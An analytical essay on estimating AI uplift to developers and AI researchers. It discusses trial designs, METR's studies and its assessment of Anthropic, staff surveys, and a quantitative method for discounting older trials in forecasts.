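Switching each person between weeks with AI and weeks without it lets researchers compare the same person's work under both conditions, but work from one week carries over into the next. A developer could have an agent write tests during an AI week and still benefit from them the following week, without AI. If colleagues share AI-written code, researchers may have to assign whole teams instead of individuals, which leaves even fewer units to compare.

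### Old tasks and old baselines

Another design keeps the tasks the same and repeats the trial whenever a new model comes out. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a LessWrong post, proposes estimating how long each task would take a person without AI, then timing people who do it with the latest AI. One suggested task is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, estimated at 80 hours for someone with no AI in 2022.

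The post puts the cost at roughly $10,000 per model for 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, or about $200 an hour. Testing with experts in a field such as cybersecurity could cost ten times as much. Using two or three engineers per task would give a better estimate but multiply the cost again.

This design needs no new no-AI condition and prevents changes in the tasks from being mistaken for changes in the models. Its weak point is the estimate of how long the work would take without AI. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours without AI, every uplift measured on it is twice as high as it should be. The comparison between models is unaffected, because the same error applies to both.

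Repeating tasks creates its own problems. An engineer who has already written an interpreter will be faster the next time, so each round needs different people for each task. The difference between rounds then partly reflects who took part, unless researchers randomly assign both the old and the new model within the same round. Solutions may also end up in later models' training data. As models improve, the original tasks cover less of what people do with AI, which is the weakness of METR's measure of uplift on old tasks.

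Researchers can compare people who use AI now with the no-AI group from an earlier trial, which medical researchers call a historical control. Because people were not randomly assigned to the two groups, differences in skill, pay or instructions can look like an effect of AI. Real tasks are especially hard to reuse. For example, anyone who tries to fix the bugs from METR's 2025 trial today can find the answers online.

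An old baseline also reflects the skills developers had when it was measured. If they have since lost practice at working without AI, the measured gain from AI will be smaller against the old baseline than against a new no-AI group. The old baseline is better for tracking how output has changed since then, while the new group is better for predicting what would happen if developers lost their AI tools now.

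Some public contests already work like repeated trials. In an April entry in METR's *Notes*, researchers classified human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Such contests provide a dated record of progress on one fixed task, and researchers don't need to recruit participants. But the number of contestants changes, and later improvements may be harder to find, so the pace of new records is a poor measure of how much AI helps each person.

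### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A study inside an AI company can cover the people forecasters care about most, who work with the newest models all day. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

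The team did not randomise anything. Its main comparison was between Anthropic's recent pace of progress and the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
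| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise the team |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the earlier pace, making almost two years' worth of progress in one year. The data include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier estimate, from the documentation for one of Anthropic's public models, was about 1.7, and argues that including the internal models makes the acceleration much harder to dismiss.

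METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more to benchmarks.

Even if the pace did double, AI may not be the only cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a summary of the assessment, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would raise the pace from 1 to about 1.7, compared with 1.9 from all causes together.

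The 1.7 is the speedup in progress. Anthropic's researchers might have to get more than 1.7 times as much done to achieve it, because progress also depends on computing power. The figure is therefore compatible with Kwa's argument that Anthropic's growth in code implies a researcher uplift above 2. But both figures rest on uncertain assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence for either.

The index also covers only well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omitted this limit when it summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

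Readers can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions. It warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

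The redactions matter especially for predictions. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

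Staff surveys are a cheaper way to get information from inside a company, but they are easy to misread. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's survey on model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

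### Advice from people who run trials

Paskov and colleagues' interviews cover many practical problems with these designs. They approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 in July and August 2025. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomised trials, with a median of 110 participants. Six studies concerned biology or biological risk, and three were unlikely ever to be made public because of security or commercial concerns.

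The experts propose shared libraries of standard tasks, common rules for control groups, and training to bring participants to a similar level of skill with AI. They also suggest phased rollouts, in which everyone gets a tool but some get it earlier. If the order is random, researchers can compare the early group with those still waiting, and nobody has to give up AI permanently. The comparison ends once everyone has the tool, so it can't measure long-term effects. Most developers already have AI, so a rollout today would usually compare a new model with an old one.

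Paskov and colleagues collected these proposals but did not test them. Ten of the experts had worked on only one such study, and only one expert worked for an AI company. The interviews took place before METR ran into widespread refusals in its second trial, so they are a better guide to mid-2025 problems than to current ones.

Another proposal is to use versioned snapshots, which keep the model the same throughout a study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* also recommends pinning the version. Otherwise, the trial's result may be an average over several models.

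Pinning makes it clear which model a trial tested, but a six-month trial that pins its model at the start ends with a model at least six months old. When a new model is released, researchers could instead randomly assign some participants to it while the rest keep the old one. This would add a comparison between models to the trial but leave fewer people in each group. In either case, the company that provides the model must keep the old version available.

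The guidelines group 33 recommendations under five principles. Under these principles, a study should have internal and external validity, measure the right thing, and draw conclusions that its statistics support, and outsiders should be able to see what the researchers did and repeat it.

The guidelines' recommendation to set the significance threshold for new causal claims at 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, could make staleness worse. An effect would have to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be significant, so the slowdown in METR's 2025 study, at about 2.2, would fall short. A trial would need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. If participants join at the same rate, four months of data collection would become almost seven.

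The stricter threshold makes sense for a claim that should hold for decades, such as one about how people learn. For the effect of a particular model, an early estimate with a wide interval may be more useful to a forecaster than a precise estimate that arrives after people have stopped using the model. The guidelines themselves put more weight on effect sizes and intervals than on whether a result passes a threshold.

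### Reporting that lets readers date a result

Readers can adjust for the age of a trial only if they know what it tested. According to the guidelines, researchers often don't report the model version, prompts, settings or interface details. Medicine already has standards for this. CONSORT-AI, a checklist for reporting clinical trials of AI, covers versions and updates, and its companion SPIRIT-AI requires researchers to plan for updates before a trial begins.

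For METR's 2025 trial, the most important details would look like this:

| Detail | METR's 2025 trial | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact models and each one's share of the work | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Compare them with current models |
| Scaffold and settings | Mostly Cursor, with its chat and agent | Judge how much the set-up got out of the models |
| Dates of the work | February to June 2025, with most tasks finished by the end of March | Work out the age of the evidence |
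| Comparison | No generative AI, but search engines allowed | Avoid comparing uplifts over different baselines |
| Newer models at publication | Claude Opus 4 | See that the result was already behind the frontier |

Researchers should report the model and scaffold version as well as the product name, because a name such as "GitHub Copilot" is not enough to identify the system tested. If participants could switch models, reporting the date and model for each task would let others check whether the effect changed. Outsiders can't inspect closed models, so they depend on saved prompts, logs and records of settings.

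In a note on newer models, researchers should also state whether they tested any of them. Rerunning a few tasks on a successor, as Iacono recommends, costs much less than a new trial, but it can't produce a new estimate of uplift, which also depends on the people using the model.

Wendering and colleagues mention the age of their models near the beginning of their article, where even readers who skim should see it. METR went further and put "Early-2025 AI" in the title of its slowdown paper.

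## How forecasters weigh an old trial

Forecasters always have to rely on trials of older models, because companies release newer ones before a trial's results appear. In 2025 and 2026, forecasters and commentators used METR's trials in four ways: as an estimate of how much AI helps people now, as a lower bound on that help, as one point on a trend, and as a measure of the gap between benchmarks and real work at one date. Each use requires different assumptions about what has changed since the trial.

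### Four uses of METR's trials

A trial is most useful for estimating AI's current effects just after publication. When METR published its slowdown result in July 2025, the AI sceptic Marcus (2025), in *AI coding may not be helping as much as you think*, called it "shocking" because coding had been the strongest use of generative AI. The title's claim about the present was fair then, but would need a new argument today. The newsletter Platformer makes the usual objection that "these studies lag far behind the pace of development in AI itself". That lag is a reason to expect a larger gain now, but a forecaster can't tell from it how much larger.

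Daniel Kokotajlo is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. In mid-2026 he put the coding uplift at AI companies at 2. He called the figure of 1.04 from METR's second trial "something like a lower bound" because the keenest AI users had stayed away from the trial. He gave more weight to other evidence, including a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 and a private estimate by Greenblatt of 1.7 for all AI research labour.

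The lower bound of 1.04 is METR's central estimate for its 47 new recruits, so the true figure could be lower because of sampling error alone. Kokotajlo also has to assume that engineers at AI companies gain at least as much as open-source developers. That is likely, since they get newer tools, but METR's trial didn't test it. Epoch AI treats its estimates for OpenAI's Codex engineers as upper bounds, and METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) does the same for savings of 1.5 to 13 times among METR's staff. These bounds are too far apart for forecasters to conclude much from them.

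The AI Futures Project would most like to use trials as points on a trend. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasters wrote that a solid trend in coding uplift would be "significantly better than the METR trend", meaning the growth of the time horizon. They now give uplift more weight than time horizons or company revenue because they have a clearer idea of how large an uplift full coding automation would bring, though they concede that time horizons are easier to measure.

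There are too few trials to establish a trend in uplift, so AI Futures Project forecasters rely mostly on staff surveys. They assume that the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) grows exponentially. Anthropic's staff reported a coding uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 in April 2026, so the reported gain rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3. The forecasters accept that staff probably overestimate the benefit, but argue that the growth rate is still informative unless the overestimate has been growing significantly.

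That argument works only for some kinds of error. If staff always report twice the true gain, the error cancels and the true gain also rose twelvefold. But if they always report 1.2 times the true uplift, the true uplifts were 1.04 and 3.33, and the gain rose 56-fold. If they always report 1.5 times the true uplift, AI was slowing them down in September, and a gain that starts below zero has no doubling time. For the same reason, METR's 2025 result, an uplift of 0.84, can't be a point on this trend. The two surveys also covered different groups, since the earlier one drew on the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code.

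A forecast can change greatly depending on whether the forecaster treats a trial's figure as an estimate or a bound. Kokotajlo expects that at an uplift of about 20, an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. He assumes the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubles every five months. At that rate, it takes about 21 months to get from an uplift of 2 to 20, but about 44 months from 1.04.

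An old trial can also correct a forecaster's starting estimate without showing how fast AI has progressed since. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project found that uplift was behind the scenario's pace, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate for early 2025. METR's slowdown result had not been available when the group wrote the scenario. Replying to a reader, AI Futures Project forecasters said they now put uplift in late 2025 about where they had once put it for early 2025. They still believed there had been significant progress during the year, so they thought the grading was arguably too harsh.

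Becker uses field experiments to measure what benchmarks miss. In a talk summarised by the conference organiser AI Engineer, Becker pointed out that benchmark tasks often come in contained environments with little human coordination, while field experiments can cover work that arises naturally in projects people know. This use of field experiments holds up best over time, because later models can't change the fact that models with impressive benchmark scores slowed down experienced developers in early 2025.

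A forecaster needs newer evidence to assume that the gap between benchmark scores and usefulness persists. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. High scores therefore still exaggerated how useful agents were, although this comparison measures code quality and not how fast anyone works.

### A discount with numbers

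People usually discount an old trial in words, which makes it hard to tell how much they are discounting it. A simple formula makes the assumptions explicit:

log uplift today = log uplift in the trial + drift × years since the trial + bias

Drift is how much log uplift grows per year as models, tools and users improve. Bias covers lasting differences between the trial and the situation the forecaster cares about, such as other workers or other tasks. If the errors in the three terms are independent, their variances add up:

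variance today = trial variance + (years × standard deviation of drift)² + bias variance

For METR's 2025 trial, the log uplift is −0.174 with a standard error of 0.079. The other inputs are illustrative guesses for about September 2026, 18 months after the trial. A drift of 0.3 a year means uplift grows by 35% annually, and a standard deviation of 0.3 allows for no growth or growth twice as fast.

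| Term | Central value | Standard deviation | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial result | −0.174 | 0.079 | 3% |
| Drift over 1.5 years | +0.45 | 0.45 | 81% |
| Bias | 0 | 0.2 | 16% |
| Log uplift today | 0.276 | 0.50 | |

The result is an uplift of about 1.3, with a 95% range from 0.5 to 3.5. A forecaster with these beliefs would see about a 70% chance that AI now speeds up such developers.

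Most of the uncertainty comes from drift. If METR had tested enough tasks to eliminate sampling error, the range would still be about 0.5 to 3.5. If the forecaster knew the drift exactly, the range would shrink to about 0.9 to 2.0. Forecasters who argue over the trial's error bars are therefore addressing about 3% of the uncertainty.

A newer trial can be more useful even if it is noisier. METR's estimate for the ten returning developers has a standard error of 0.144, almost twice the older trial's, but the work took place about ten months before September 2026 instead of 18. With the same drift and bias, the newer estimate gives an uplift of about 1.6 and a range from 0.8 to 3.1. If the forecaster raises the standard deviation of the bias from 0.2 to 0.3 because so many developers and tasks were missing, the range widens to 0.7 to 3.5, which is still narrower than the older trial's.

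The right drift depends on the outcome. The gains Demirer and colleagues found between autocomplete and the full set of tools, spread over four years, imply a drift of about 0.17 a year for commits but only 0.04 for releases.

The formula also assumes that drift and bias are unrelated, but they may be related because stronger models both speed up work and change which tasks people choose. If the two errors tend to go in the same direction, the true range is even wider.

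### Surveys and trials from different years

Surveys seem to avoid the problem of outdated results because researchers can collect answers in weeks. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more valuable AI made their work at three dates. The median answers were 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

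Taken at face value, the first two answers imply a drift of 0.43 a year. But respondents gave both answers at the same time and had to answer for 2025 from memory. People who believe AI has improved a lot will tend to give a low figure for the past. METR wants to survey the same people again so it can compare their forecasts with what they later report.

It also looked closely at the seven respondents who gave at least two value estimates of 10 or more. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

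Surveys generally give larger gains than field experiments do. It is tempting to conclude that people exaggerate and to correct every survey by the difference. METR warns that the dates get in the way. Researchers ran most of the relevant experiments in 2024 or earlier, apart from METR's own two trials, and most of the relevant surveys in 2025 or later, when models could do far more by themselves. The difference between a survey and a trial therefore combines two things:

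survey uplift ÷ trial uplift = overestimation × growth in uplift between the two dates

Suppose a 2024 trial finds an uplift of 1.1 and a 2026 survey finds an uplift of 2, which is 1.82 times as high. If true uplift grew by 35% a year, two years of growth would explain the whole difference, and the survey respondents would be right. If it did not grow at all, they would be exaggerating by 82%. A forecaster cannot tell which is the case from these two numbers alone.

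METR knows of only one study, Becker and colleagues' 2025 trial, that collected both self-reports and measured results from the same people on the same measure. The developers in the trial thought afterwards that they had worked 1.25 times as fast, but the true figure was 0.84, so they overstated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's figure of 2 for March 2026 by 1.5 gives 1.3.

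That matches the result of the discounting formula, but the match is weak support for either because both calculations start from the same 16 developers. The correction also comes from a question about speed, while the survey was about value, and people may have become better or worse at judging AI since 2025.

### From merged code to a researcher's output

Forecasters can also avoid relying on an old trial by estimating uplift from current output. In July, Kwa argued that AI gives Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2, based on the company's eightfold rise in merged code.

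Kwa's simple formula, M^β, which gives about 2.8, holds if researchers keep spending the same share of their time on coding. Kwa also tried a more general one, which lets them move time towards or away from it:

uplift = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Here β is again the share of time spent coding before AI, g is how many times faster AI makes coding, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Nobody outside Anthropic can observe g. But for each σ, only one value of g leads researchers who use their time well to produce 8 times as much code:

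| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup needed (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it, so they can only reach 8 times the output if AI has made coding extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a modest speedup is enough. These effects almost cancel when output has risen about 7.4-fold (e²), which is close to 8, so the similarity of the results is partly luck.

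Kwa's argument is much less robust to the other inputs. Kwa fixes β at 0.5, roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable, and admits substantial uncertainty about it. The simple formula gives an uplift below 2 if researchers spent less than a third of their time coding before AI, since the cube root of 8 is 2. AI may also speed up routine code more than important code. When Kwa allowed for that, the estimate fell to between 2.33 and 2.66.

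The assumption that researchers use their time well is harder to defend. If the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated held at Anthropic, AI would have to make coding about 270 times as fast for researchers to choose to write 8 times as much code. It seems more likely that they write more code than is useful. METR's staff now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a viewer for the dependencies between a project's tasks.

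Greenblatt has made a similar point about the share of code that AI writes. According to a reader's comment quoting him at Redwood Research, where he works, he guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily generate "lots of very low value code". The reader objected that the quality of committed code must then have fallen a long way. But well-written code can still have little value, as with a polished dashboard that nobody needs.

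Nate Rush also thinks an uplift of 2 is plausible, but he thinks Kwa infers too much from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than 8-fold. The formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

Kwa's best reply is that wordiness can't explain most of the growth in output since late 2025. Output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. AI already wrote most of the code by late 2025, and newer models don't seem much wordier. Even if the whole of the first 2.5-fold increase was padding, a 3.2-fold increase remains, which implies an uplift of about 1.8. This reply doesn't address the possibility that researchers have kept adding code of little value.

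Kwa's estimate also concerns researchers' work, not the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt has suggested that progress speeds up roughly in proportion to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a labour uplift of 2.8 would speed up progress by a factor of 1.77. This may be why Anthropic said in April that its AI-driven acceleration was "well short" of a doubling.

The merged-code figures are current, but Kwa's correction for wordiness comes from ten developers in METR's 2025 trial, so an estimate designed to use present-day output still depends partly on old models.

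### The case against discounting

Forecasters can excuse any disappointing trial result by discounting it for age. New models come out before a trial is finished, so critics can always point to a newer model, and they can raise the same objection to the next trial. Someone who reasons this way can believe in large gains for years without any trial that supports the belief.

People also apply this objection selectively. Many who dismissed the 2025 slowdown because the trial used old models kept citing favourable trials of much older ones. Peng and colleagues' trial of GitHub Copilot dates from 2022, and people still cite its 55.8% time saving. The posts that Bowley criticised were just as uncritical of METR's −18% figure.

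Past forecasts are another reason for caution. Experts forecasting the result of the 2025 trial expected an uplift of about 1.6, but the result was 0.84. People who say that the latest models have changed everything often rely on their impressions from daily use, and similar impressions misled the trial's participants.

These are good arguments against ignoring an old trial, but not against adjusting its estimate for age. The adjustment should both shift the estimate and widen its range. In the worked example, it changed a slowdown into a probable speedup, but left about a 30% chance that AI still does not help.

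Applied consistently, the same method gives much less weight to the favourable trial. About 4.25 years separate June 2022 and September 2026, so a drift of 0.3 a year raises Copilot's uplift from 2.26 to about 8. The 95% range is roughly 0.6 to 100, even without sampling error, so the 2022 trial provides almost no information about the present.

The record of forecasts is also more mixed than the 2025 trial suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which people predicted that year's results. The AI Futures Project reports that respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88%, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering looked "much too conservative" about a month later.

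Forecasters have thus erred in both directions about models and money. But in the clearest test, they were far too optimistic about how much AI speeds people up, and the AI Futures Project had to lower its own estimate too. This is a reason to assume that uplift drifts less than benchmark progress would suggest, but not that it doesn't drift at all.

### Rules for welcome and unwelcome results

Forecasters can best avoid making excuses later by stating in advance what the next trial should show. If METR's 2025 trial were repeated exactly in September 2026, a forecaster using the inputs above would expect an uplift of about 1.3 and be surprised by anything outside 0.5 to 3.3. If the repeat were as precise as the original and found 0.84 again, the estimated drift would fall from 0.3 a year to about 0.02, and the forecaster could no longer discount the first trial because of its age.

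For *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) what they would predict if AI reached certain scores. One question asked how likely rapid acceleration would be if AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. Forecasters could answer the same kind of question about field trials before each trial's results come out.

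Such a commitment works only if the forecaster defines the measure. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain among its staff, Greenblatt asked in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* what the company meant. On one straightforward reading, AI would be worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. He wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if that were true. This test is far more demanding than a survey answer about speed.

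Forecasters should also respond more to a run of surprises than to a single one. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt explains that two models beating his expectations wasn't much reason to change his view, since some variation is normal. He changed it after the next models also beat his expectations and he had seen agents complete very large tasks. By the same standard, a forecaster should update a little on one trial that found a slowdown among 16 developers, and a lot if a second trial with newer models also found one.

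Competing forecasts are most useful where they disagree about something measurable. An uplift of 2 would grow to about 6.3 in a year if the gain above 1 doubled every five months, while METR's survey respondents expected 2.5. The first figure is for coding at AI companies and the second is for the value of technical work in general, so both could be right. But if METR surveys its respondents again in March 2027 and runs the same survey inside an AI company, as it has proposed, the results could be evidence against either forecast.
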